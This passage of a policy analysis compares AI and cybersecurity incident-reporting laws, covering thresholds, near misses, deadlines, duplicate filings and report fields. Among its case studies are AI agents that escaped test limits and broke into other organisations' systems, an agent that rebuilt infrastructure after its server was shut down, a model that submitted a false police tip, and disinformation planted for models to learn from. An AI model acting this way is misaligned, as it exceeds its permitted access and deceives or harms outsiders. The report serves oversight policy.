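6. Does containing the incident require countries to coordinate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. If harm was narrowly averted, did the event reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

The result is one of three classifications. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means sharing information or offering support is enough, and "discard" means no international response is needed. Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten cases, then varied the facts to see when the classification would change.

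| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | Severe when judged together |
| Researchers entered an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when judged together |
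| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Below the threshold for escalation |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |
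| Russian military intelligence funded AI-generated influence campaigns | Escalate | Pattern, international spread and lasting damage |
| A pro-Kremlin network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Pattern, international spread and lasting damage |

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, but less well for harm that builds up. Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. A single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but Gomez and colleagues scored the combined harm at 4 or 5. Without the fourth criterion, which groups related events, the framework would have missed both the images and the psychological harm.

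Even then, the severity scale did not fit the two cases well. Neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's quantified descriptions. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no method for combining those scores, so the assessors had to decide whether to escalate by judging each case as a whole.

The study is small, and one team wrote the criteria, chose the cases and classified them. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might reach different conclusions. They tested their own framework rather than the laws, and based their criticisms of the laws on comparing the legal texts with the cases. The study can therefore show that a particular design misses certain events, but not how often. The Hugging Face break-in was not among the ten cases, but it would probably have met the third criterion, because OpenAI lost control of its agents.

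Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that lead laws to miss incidents.

**Waiting for confirmed harm.** A developer may learn that someone has stolen its weights, or that its model has helped with a weapon, and never see the consequences, because those happen elsewhere. The people who could observe the harm may not know about the earlier event. Global health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. (Gomez and colleagues describe SB 53's limb on stolen weights as covering property damage too, but they cite the law's whistleblower chapter. The reporting chapter requires death or bodily injury.)

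SB 53 measures catastrophic risk by the damage from "a single incident" and has no rule for adding up related incidents. But the EU's rules for financial firms, known as DORA, require them to combine technology incidents that share a root cause.

**One mistake is to set thresholds that nobody can apply in practice.** A developer cannot easily tell from its own data whether it has infringed a fundamental right. California's numerical thresholds are clear, but so high that a breach causing documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below them. DORA again offers a middle way. It has several measurable thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses.

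Some harms are continuing conditions, with no start date or single event to report. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The company would have to report permanently if that figure triggered a report, and the regulator would never be told if it didn't.

For this last kind of harm, the study proposes *tolerance-based monitoring*. Banks already do something similar with fraud: they expect some losses, track the normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI companies would first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously and report when harm spikes, keeps rising or crosses a fixed threshold.

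Setting a common baseline is difficult because developers measure different things. OpenAI counts risk factors for mental illness, whereas Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential", roughly the potential for a conversation to distort a user's beliefs or choices. Anthropic found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 of the interactions it studied, and the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Regulators cannot combine or compare the two companies' figures. Developers also hold nearly all the data, so without common rules each would set its own baseline. If that baseline is already harmful, a system that detects only changes will miss the harm, so the system would also need a fixed upper limit.

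### Near misses and the burden of reporting them

Requiring harm gives companies a reasonably clear line and regulators a manageable number of reports, but it excludes harmless failures, which can have the same causes as disastrous ones. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the first aim of the EU reporting duty is to give authorities early warning of harmful patterns, but a rule that requires serious harm can provide that warning only after the first serious case.

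Wei and Heim include near misses in their working definition of an incident, and GovAI recommends making them reportable by law. The main objection is the number of reports this would generate. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are 300 times as frequent as harmful events. They also cite hospital studies in which 82% of safety events caused no injury, 18% caused minor injury and fewer than 1% caused serious injury, or four to five harmless events for each harmful one. The first ratio is more than 60 times the second, which suggests that the reporting burden depends heavily on what counts as a near miss.

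Each report can be short. California's form has to ask for only four things: the date, why the event qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later. The duty to report applies only to frontier developers, not to the many businesses that use their models.

Detecting near misses probably takes more work than reporting them. Sidhu and colleagues note that automated monitors generate many alerts that people must check. The monitors also miss many incidents. In one analysis they cite of generative AI cloud services, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Still, a company that tests agents able to break into other firms' computers needs to watch those agents closely whether or not it has to report anything.

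According to Gomez and colleagues, no binding AI framework requires near misses to be reported, so nobody has measured the cost of such a rule. They suggest requiring a report before harm occurs when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the harm. Their list of immediate triggers applies these conditions. A duty limited to weapons assistance, stolen weights and loss of control would produce far fewer reports than one covering every near miss. Reporting other near misses could remain voluntary, as it mostly is in aviation.

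### Testing and internal use

OpenAI's break-in, Google's intrusions and an Anthropic model's unintended visa applications happened during tests, so a definition of reportable incidents limited to public products would have excluded all three.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment, so the law is less limited in this respect than the debate about it suggests. Its reporting form also includes a question about internal use, and New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires the same question. The Hugging Face incident fell below California's threshold, apparently because it did not cause severe harm rather than because it happened in a test. It is less clear whether a model still in training counts as a "frontier model", since SB 53 defines the term by the computing power with which a model "was trained".

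It is reasonable to argue that tests should be treated differently, because developers test models in order to make them fail, and a duty to report every failure could discourage demanding tests. SB 53 deals with this by excluding deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. But the exclusion depends on the purpose of the test, which the developer defines. The federal definition instead depends on whether the agents broke the limits their operator had set. An agent that leaves the sandbox has therefore caused a control incident, but one that hacks its assigned target has not. This approach seems better because a regulator can check what the agent did against the written instructions and network rules for the test.

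### One failure, many occurrences

The visa case also raises the question of how to count incidents. Anthropic had asked a model to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. Hoefer reports that the model filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

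This could count as one incident or 20, and under SB 53 it probably counts as none. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases as an open problem, along with how to count harm from one model spread over many deployments. The OECD's definition allows "a series of events" to be a single incident, but has no rule for when a series ends.

Grouping incidents by root cause, as DORA does, would work here. Anthropic would file one report with the number of occurrences and their dates, which would spare the regulator 19 near-identical forms and still show that the problem had lasted for months. For failures that involve several developers, someone would also have to compare reports between companies, which Gomez and colleagues consider feasible if the data are suitably anonymised.

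A failure that recurs after an attempted fix deserves its own report. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board after the company had taken its server offline, which strongly suggested that the fix had not worked. A reporting rule alone would not have been enough, however, because no alert flagged the unusual activity until 19 July.

### Proposals to widen California's law

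On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. OpenAI was the first major AI developer to do so, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. Chen (2026) also reported the request in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

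The request comes from a company that would have to comply, which weakens the claim that a broader duty would be unworkable. But OpenAI defined the new category narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably Google's intrusions, but not the server outage of 4 July, which affected only OpenAI, or the visa applications, which involved no confidential information. The internet access in May is a borderline case, because "could" might extend to agents that had the means to attack someone but had not done so.

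GovAI's recommendations go further by adding near misses and covering internal use, training and evaluation, without requiring a threat to another company's secrets. The Carnegie Endowment also says California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The federal definition of a control incident would be a useful starting point for an amendment, because it already covers training and testing and does not require outside harm. California would need to define "significant" before attaching penalties.

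SB 53's built-in review does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", so lawmakers would have to review it themselves. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates needed to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027 with the same definition of "critical safety incident".

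## Setting deadlines and avoiding duplicate reports

An early report can help limit the damage, but the company writing it rarely knows yet what happened. Cybersecurity regulators addressed this with *staged reporting*, in which a company sends a short notice within hours or days, then fuller reports as the facts emerge. AI reporting rules borrow from cybersecurity laws and could draw the same main complaint, that one attack can oblige a company to file half a dozen reports with different offices on different schedules.

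### How five cybersecurity laws stage their reports

Three of the laws are European. NIS2 applies to larger organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health, and DORA applies to financial firms. GDPR, the general data protection law, applies to almost anyone who handles personal data. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a disclosure rule for listed companies. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will cover organisations in 16 critical sectors once its detailed rules take effect.

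| Law | What starts the clock | First report | Later reports | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours | 72 hours after awareness; final report a month after that notification | National cyber response team or regulator | Maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for "essential" organisations, €7 million or 1.4% for "important" ones |
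| DORA | Classifying an incident as major | 4 hours, and within 24 hours of awareness | 72 hours after the first report; final report a month later | National financial supervisor | Set by each member state |
| GDPR | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours, where feasible | In phases, without undue delay | Data protection authority; also the people affected, if the risk to them is high | Fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
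| SEC rule | Deciding that an incident is material to investors | 4 business days | An amendment once missing details are available | The public, through a securities filing | SEC enforcement action |
| CIRCIA | Reasonably believing that a covered incident occurred; paying a ransom | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Promptly, when substantial new information appears | The cybersecurity agency CISA | Subpoena, then a lawsuit and possible contempt of court |

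NIS2 has the clearest stages. In the 24-hour warning, the organisation mainly has to indicate whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The 72-hour notification adds a first assessment of severity and impact, with any technical traces of the attacker. Only the final report has to explain the likely cause and the remedies. If the incident is still going on after a month, the organisation sends a progress report and completes the final one within a month of dealing with it.

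CIRCIA has no fixed second reporting stage. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, a company must keep updating CISA until it gives notice that the incident is over and fully resolved. Congress also barred CISA from demanding the first report sooner than 72 hours. Under the same title, if a company doesn't report, CISA first asks it for information and can issue a subpoena if it has no adequate answer after 72 hours. If the company ignores the subpoena, CISA can ask the attorney general to sue. So a company that reports late but answers the first request faces little direct punishment.

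The event that starts the clock can matter more than the number of hours. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities treat a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data, which leaves time for a short investigation first. CIRCIA's "reasonably believes" works similarly. Under DORA and the SEC rule, the clock starts when the company decides that an incident is major (DORA) or material (SEC), so a company could gain time by deciding slowly. The SEC therefore requires companies to judge materiality without unreasonable delay. DORA sets a 24-hour limit, but a bank that recognises only later that an incident is major still gets four hours from that point.

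Two of the laws also set deadlines for the recipient. These matter because a strict deadline for companies achieves little if the recipient is slow to act on the report. CISA must pass a CIRCIA report to other relevant federal agencies within 24 hours of receiving it. Under NIS2, the authority should reply to an early warning within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if asked, advice. California's SB 53 lets the state decide whether to pass a report on at all.

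### CIRCIA's unfinished rule

Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022 because no single agency could see all the cyberattacks on US critical infrastructure. More than four and a half years later, private companies still had no duty to report under the law. It left CISA to define which organisations and incidents are covered, and CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for doing so. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only civilian federal agencies must report incidents to CISA. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the draft text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how far it departs from the 2024 proposal.

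That proposal, CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), contains the best available estimate of what a broad reporting duty costs. CISA expected the rule to cover 316,244 organisations, which would file 210,525 reports between 2023 and 2033. It estimated the total cost at $2.6 billion, with $1.4 billion falling on industry and $1.2 billion on the federal government.

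These figures work out at about $12,000 per report, but industry would spend most of its share on work other than writing reports. CISA expected the largest cost to be learning what the rule requires, followed by preserving data and records, and then reporting. With two reports for every three covered organisations, at least a third of the organisations would never file one. A law limited to frontier AI developers would avoid most of the learning cost because it would cover few companies. The government's costs may be harder to reduce. They cover the staff and systems that receive, analyse and share reports, and an AI office needs some of both however few reports arrive.

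The proposal drew hundreds of comments, and CISA held public meetings in June 2026 to discuss the objections. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) describe the main ones in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*. Many participants wanted CISA to stop covering companies merely because of their size. Several warned that the definition of an incident would flood the agency with low-value reports, since it would apply even when the affected systems were not critical. CISA committed to no changes, but it kept asking the critics for exact wording and objective criteria. That was reasonable, because a regulator can't do much with advice to "narrow the scope" unless someone proposes a rule that companies could apply quickly during an incident.

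### One attack, six reports

An invented case shows how the duties pile up. A US bank has a subsidiary in Germany that shares its computer systems. At 09:00 on a Monday, the bank confirms that intruders have copied customer records and disabled a payment system. At 15:00 the subsidiary classifies the incident as major, and on Wednesday the parent company decides that it is material to investors. If CIRCIA's rules were in force and covered the bank, the group would owe at least these reports:

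- **Monday, 19:00.** First DORA notification to the German financial supervisor.
- **Tuesday, 21:00.** Notice to the parent's US banking regulator, which has a separate 36-hour rule.
- **Thursday, 09:00.** GDPR notification to a German data protection authority.
- **Thursday, 09:00.** CIRCIA report to CISA.
- **Thursday, 19:00.** Intermediate DORA report, if the subsidiary sent the first one at the deadline.
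- **The following Tuesday.** SEC filing.

That makes six reports to five recipients in just over a week, not counting any required by US state law. CISA notes that all 50 states require companies to report or disclose at least some data breaches.

The count of 45 federal requirements at 22 agencies that Wei and Heim cite comes from a report that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sent to Congress in September 2023. IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex, federal report finds* (2023) said another seven were on the way. According to Simon, Ridgway and colleagues' *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023), DHS drew on the leaders of 33 departments and agencies and found that requirements sometimes conflicted. TechTarget reported that the rules differed mainly in how they defined an incident, how companies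 had to file, how quickly they had to do so, and what the report had to contain.

Some of these differences have good reasons. CISA observes that rules meant to protect national or economic security tend to set shorter deadlines and require reports to a federal agency, whereas privacy rules often require the company to tell the people affected. It is harder to justify making a company describe the same facts in several incompatible forms.

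To reduce duplication, CIRCIA exempts a company from reporting to CISA if it must already give another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar schedule. But the exemption applies only if the two agencies have an agreement and a system for sharing the reports. The 2024 proposed rule named no existing requirement that would qualify, and Fein and colleagues expect any harmonisation in the final rule to be limited. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has been more optimistic, saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

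Meanwhile, the number of reporting duties has kept growing. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) describes another 72-hour reporting duty, for government contractors, that is close to being finalised. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has now held three expert panels on the problem. According to *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, participants at the latest panel again heard that a single incident at a utility can require reports to several agencies with different deadlines and definitions.

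**Early notices can also contain very little.** In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed under the SEC rule that state-backed Russian hackers had read some of its executives' email, but said it had not yet determined whether the incident was likely to materially affect its finances. Other companies filed similar notices, and in May 2024 a senior SEC official, Erik Gerding, asked companies to use a different section of the form until they had decided that an incident was material. He was concerned that investors would be unable to tell the serious incidents from the rest. The same notice could have been useful to another company facing the same hackers. The usefulness of a brief early notice therefore depends on who receives it, and NIS2 avoids the problem by requiring very little information at first and having it sent to people who can respond.

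In the first hours of an attack, the employees who know the most about it are usually trying to stop it, and filling in forms takes time away from that work. At the June meetings, participants pressed CISA on how much information it wanted within 72 hours. CISA replied that a company with limited details could send the rest later. Some participants also feared that a central store of reports would reveal the design and unfixed weaknesses of their systems. CISA seemed open to asking for less, which would help with both concerns. CIRCIA also lets a law firm, insurer or incident response company file on the victim's behalf, although the victim remains responsible. Most of the evidence about this burden comes from companies that want lighter rules, and none of the sources here measures how often reporting has slowed a response. Even so, a shorter form would save responders time, because they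 can answer two or three questions far more quickly than 30.

### Common definitions, common forms and single portals

Federal News Network reported in 2023 that DHS's main remedies were a standard definition of a "reportable cyber incident" and a common form that would satisfy several rules. The department wanted agencies to adopt the definition "wherever practicable" and let them adapt it to their own sectors. This flexibility made agreement easier, but each adaptation brings back some of the differences the definition was meant to remove.

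Neither remedy had produced a single federal report by late 2026. CISA introduced a better form of its own on 9 November. The form records whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and describes the attacker's behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques. CISA hopes the more consistent data will help it recognise when apparently separate incidents belong to one campaign. But Mascellino reports that CISA's announcement did not mention CIRCIA or whether companies would use the form under the coming rule.

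In April 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, finalised a common form called the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE). It is a set of standard fields for reporting operational incidents, including cyberattacks, at banks and other financial firms. The fields cover initial, intermediate and final reports, and a machine-readable version lets software fill in and compare them. Each national regulator can choose which optional fields to use and can keep its own thresholds and deadlines.

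That flexibility is probably why the board finished the format within a few years. Governments that disagree about how fast a bank should report an attack can still agree on how to record when the attack happened. FIRE's weakness is that it is voluntary, and a bank saves effort only when at least two of its regulators accept it. AI authorities are in an easier position than financial regulators were, because most have only just designed their forms or have yet to do so.

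**A single entry point** keeps the reporting duties under each law but lets companies file once. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed one portal for incident reports under NIS2, DORA, GDPR and two other laws, on electronic identification and the resilience of critical services. The portal would pass each report to every authority entitled to it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would build and run it. The proposal would also extend the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require companies to notify the authority only when a breach is likely to put people at high risk.

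The portal was part of a larger package called the Digital Omnibus, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. ENISA would then have about 18 months to build it. The Commission left the AI Act off the list of laws the portal would cover. A company whose AI system exposed personal data in a serious incident would therefore file its GDPR report through the portal and still have to send a separate report under the AI Act.

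The AI Act avoids some duplication. If the provider of certain high-risk systems already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only violations of fundamental rights. This spares the company a second report, but the AI authority then depends on the other regulator to pass on everything else. SB 53's option of following a designated federal rule carries a similar risk for California. CIRCIA allows exemptions only once a sharing agreement exists. This takes longer to arrange but is safer, and AI laws could copy it.

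### Deadlines for AI incidents

AI rules generally allow more time than cybersecurity rules.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Becoming aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | An incomplete first report may be followed by a complete one |
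| EU code of practice (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | At least every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| California, SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The developer may amend its report |
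| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Determining that a critical safety incident occurred | 72 hours | – |

The code of practice sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 of the AI Act does not. The Commission published the code in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show how it does so. The AI Office can fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

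The code is the only one of these rules with a full sequence of staged reports. It also varies the deadline by type of harm, giving a developer a day or two when a power grid is failing and longer when the facts will take time to establish. SB 53 makes a cruder distinction, giving a developer 15 days unless someone's life is in immediate danger. An AI agent moving through another company's servers would therefore not shorten the deadline unless it also threatened people physically.

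The start date of the EU's duty to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems has become uncertain. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 to give companies time to prepare. Two months later it proposed postponing the main obligations for high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The incident reporting article is in a different chapter of the Act, so postponing those obligations does not by itself settle when reporting begins. A provider could reasonably ask why it should have to report incidents involving a system before most of the rules for that system apply.

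The Hugging Face attack is a rough test of the code's five-day limit, assuming it counted as a serious incident. OpenAI says it recognised on 20 July that its agents were involved, which would have made a report due by 25 July. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised this on 16 July, which would have made the deadline 21 July, the day it went public. A Commission official said OpenAI had informed Brussels before going public, which would have met either deadline. But Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, so a company can meet a deadline that runs from its own awareness and still report too late to help the victim.

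### The false tip to Philadelphia police

A smaller incident at Anthropic shows why. On 18 July 2026, the company's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model falsely claimed that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

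The police system marked the tip as spam, so no homicide detective saw it. On 28 September, Anthropic discovered what had happened. It told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later. It also notified the White House. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Of the 81 days between the tip and the notice, Anthropic took 72 to detect the incident and nine to report it. The incident probably fell below the threshold of every AI reporting law, since it caused no serious harm, but the table shows what different deadlines would have achieved if they had applied.

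| Deadline, counted from detection | Latest date for notice | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic did | 7 October | 81 |
| 15 days, as in California | 13 October | 87 |
| 72 hours, as in New York | 1 October | 75 |
| 24 hours, as in NIS2's first stage | 29 September | 73 |

Anthropic would have met California's deadline with six days to spare. New York's deadline would have brought the notice forward by only six days, and even an immediate report on 28 September would have come after a 72-day delay. The police might not have heard sooner either, because these AI rules direct reports to regulators and emergency authorities. GDPR is more useful here because it requires a company to warn people directly when a breach puts them at high risk.

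Other cases suggest that slow detection is common. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests, the earliest in April. Two of the three had not noticed, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, so complaints from victims would not have revealed those break-ins. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, but SecurityWeek reports that the scan missed a separate batch, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. That batch contained a fourth break-in, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

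Deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of an incident can reward it for not looking. Anthropic had something to report because it searched its records. A developer that kept poor logs and never reviewed them would have appeared to have fewer incidents and faced no deadline. Faster reporting after detection is still useful, particularly when an agent is active and another company can shut it out, but it doesn't shorten the time before detection, which was the longest part of the delay in Philadelphia.

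US health privacy law partly addresses this problem. Under HIPAA, a hospital or insurer must notify patients of a data breach without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it. A breach counts as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. The organisation is treated as knowing what any employee or agent knows, except the person who caused the breach. At OpenAI, one team knew about the message board, but that knowledge never reached the leaders handling the July outage. Under a similar clause in an AI law, the company could not have argued that it became aware only when the news reached the right manager.

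"Reasonable diligence" needs a clearer definition, however, and hospitals have had much longer than AI developers to work out what it means. A law could set a minimum by requiring developers to monitor agents that have internet access and to review their records at fixed intervals. OpenAI has already asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation. If Anthropic had reviewed its records every month and caught the tip, police would have been notified within about five weeks under a 72-hour deadline, instead of nearly 12. The rule would also have to specify how complete a review must be, because a scan of 141,000 transcripts missed a break-in.

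## Choosing what a report must contain

The fields on a report form, and which of them are optional, limit what anyone can learn from the reports later. For example, Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false tip to Philadelphia police. Calculating that delay requires both the date the model sent the tip and the date the company discovered it. The OECD's common framework has only one date field, for the first known occurrence, and reporters may leave it blank.

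### How the OECD cut 88 criteria to 29

The OECD began with four sources: its own scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, its portal for product recalls and its AI incident monitor. Perset and colleagues found 88 criteria in them for describing an AI system, an incident or a faulty product. They kept ten, such as country and affected groups, because at least three of the four sources used them. They added another 19 that they considered essential and the first ten did not cover, such as details of the person submitting the report.

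| Group | Candidates | Kept | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | Title, date, country, developer |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | Severity, type and amount of harm |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | Affected groups, effects on human rights |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | Industry, critical infrastructure |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | Link to the training data |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | Link to the model, usage rights |
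| Task and output | 5 | 2 | Task, level of autonomy |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | Actions taken, steps to reproduce the incident |

The largest cuts were to technical details. Of 25 candidates on data and models, four were kept, and three of those are checkboxes with room for a short explanation. This suits one of the OECD's aims, a form that anyone can fill in. But two of the four sources rely mainly on press coverage, so the recurrence test partly favours facts that journalists tend to report. Perset and colleagues accept that authorities may want companies with inside knowledge to report more about causes.

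Only seven of the OECD's 29 criteria are mandatory: the title, the description, how the AI system relates to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the product and the organisations behind it are optional. This makes sense when the public can submit reports, because someone harmed by a chatbot may not know whose model it runs on, and rejecting incomplete forms would lose their report. A company reporting its own model doesn't have this problem, and the OECD lets each reporting system make more fields mandatory.

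### Four schemes compared

The European Commission has written separate templates for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models with systemic risk. CSET's proposed components for a mandatory scheme cover the type of incident, the harm, technical data, those affected and the context. Sidhu and colleagues compared both with the OECD framework.

Agarwal and Nene, two researchers at Indian government institutions, propose a fourth scheme in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). It has 26 public fields and four confidential fields about the submission. They checked the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC against the public fields. By their count, the two registers shared only five: an ID, a title, a date, the deployer and the developer. Neither had a field for severity, cause or software version.

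| | Commission | OECD | CSET | Agarwal and Nene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Start, end and detection | First known occurrence | A timeline | Date of the incident, with the time if relevant |
| System involved | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | Name, version, autonomy, usage rights, interaction with other systems | System cards, model cards and datasheets | Name, version, technology, purpose, transparency, developer and deployer |
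| Cause | What went wrong and the likely cause; the root cause can wait for the final report | Six kinds of link between system and incident, plus data and model | Detailed categories from the start | One field, with four categories for digital infrastructure |
| Harm | Mainly harm to users | Severity, type, amount and affected groups | Adds dimensions such as frequency and whether the harm can be repaired | Severity, plus eight fields for different kinds of harm |

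The Commission's date fields are the most useful because they show how long detection took. However, Sidhu and colleagues point out that the templates do not define "end date". It could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped, which may be months apart.

The Commission's questions about the system suit a medical device better than a model that its developer runs on its own servers and updates often. An investigator would learn much more from the documents CSET asks for, but few victims could supply them. Sidhu and colleagues attribute these differences to a lack of agreement about what reports are for. A report meant to flag an event for investigation can be short, but causal analysis requires technical detail, and finding patterns requires the same facts about every system.

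The Commission's open questions about cause let a company admit that it does not know yet, but they may produce vague answers. The OECD and CSET categories are easier to count, but they encourage the reporter to settle on an explanation early. Focusing on harm to users is too narrow for incidents involving agents, since neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police were using the models that affected them.

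Sidhu and colleagues propose their own template. Reporters file in stages under one ID and mark each date and figure as known, estimated or unknown. They first describe what the system observably did, then give suspected causes in a separate section. They complete the system section once for each AI system involved, and count users and non-users separately in the impact section. The template defines the end date as the day the system returned to normal functioning. This makes the end date clear but leaves no place to record when the harm ended. Sidhu and colleagues call the template a starting point for harmonisation, and it is the best of these designs for staged reporting.

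### Why coders disagree

A *taxonomy* is a set of categories for sorting incidents, usually by cause or by harm. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy sorts them by cause, covering the system's purpose, its technology and the technical failure. The person classifying the incident marks each label as "known" or "potential". The MIT AI Risk Repository has a simpler taxonomy of causes, based on whether a person or an AI system was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and when it arose.

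CSET separates tangible harm, such as an observable injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may still occur. MIT has a second taxonomy that sorts cases into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

Two careful coders can classify the same event differently because the categories overlap. Under the OECD's categories, an AI system is the "direct cause" if it malfunctions, while an operator's faulty configuration is "human error". Both could apply to the break-ins by Anthropic's models during cybersecurity tests. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes the break-ins to a malfunction of the models resulting from misconfigured test environments. Anthropic explained that its prompts had told Claude it had no internet access, when the test machines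 were online, and had set no limits on where Claude could look for the target. A coder could reasonably call that human error. The OECD lets coders select both causes, but a coder who does so will produce different totals from one who selects only one.

Coders also disagree about what belongs in a register. AIAAIC lists smog from gas turbines at a data centre run by the AI company xAI. Agarwal and Nene object that no AI application caused the smog, but AIAAIC's choice is also defensible because the OECD definition covers indirect harm to the environment from the development or use of AI.

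The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies because its creator, Sean McGregor, assumed that reasonable people would classify incidents differently. This works because labels for cause and harm describe different things, and one record can hold both. If a label proves unhelpful, someone can reread the record and assign another.

Legal definitions are harder to combine than taxonomies because they determine who has to report. If definitions conflict, a company may have to report an event in one country but not in another. Relabelling can't fill this gap later, because an event that no one had to report may leave no record. Governments therefore need to reconcile their definitions more urgently than their taxonomies.

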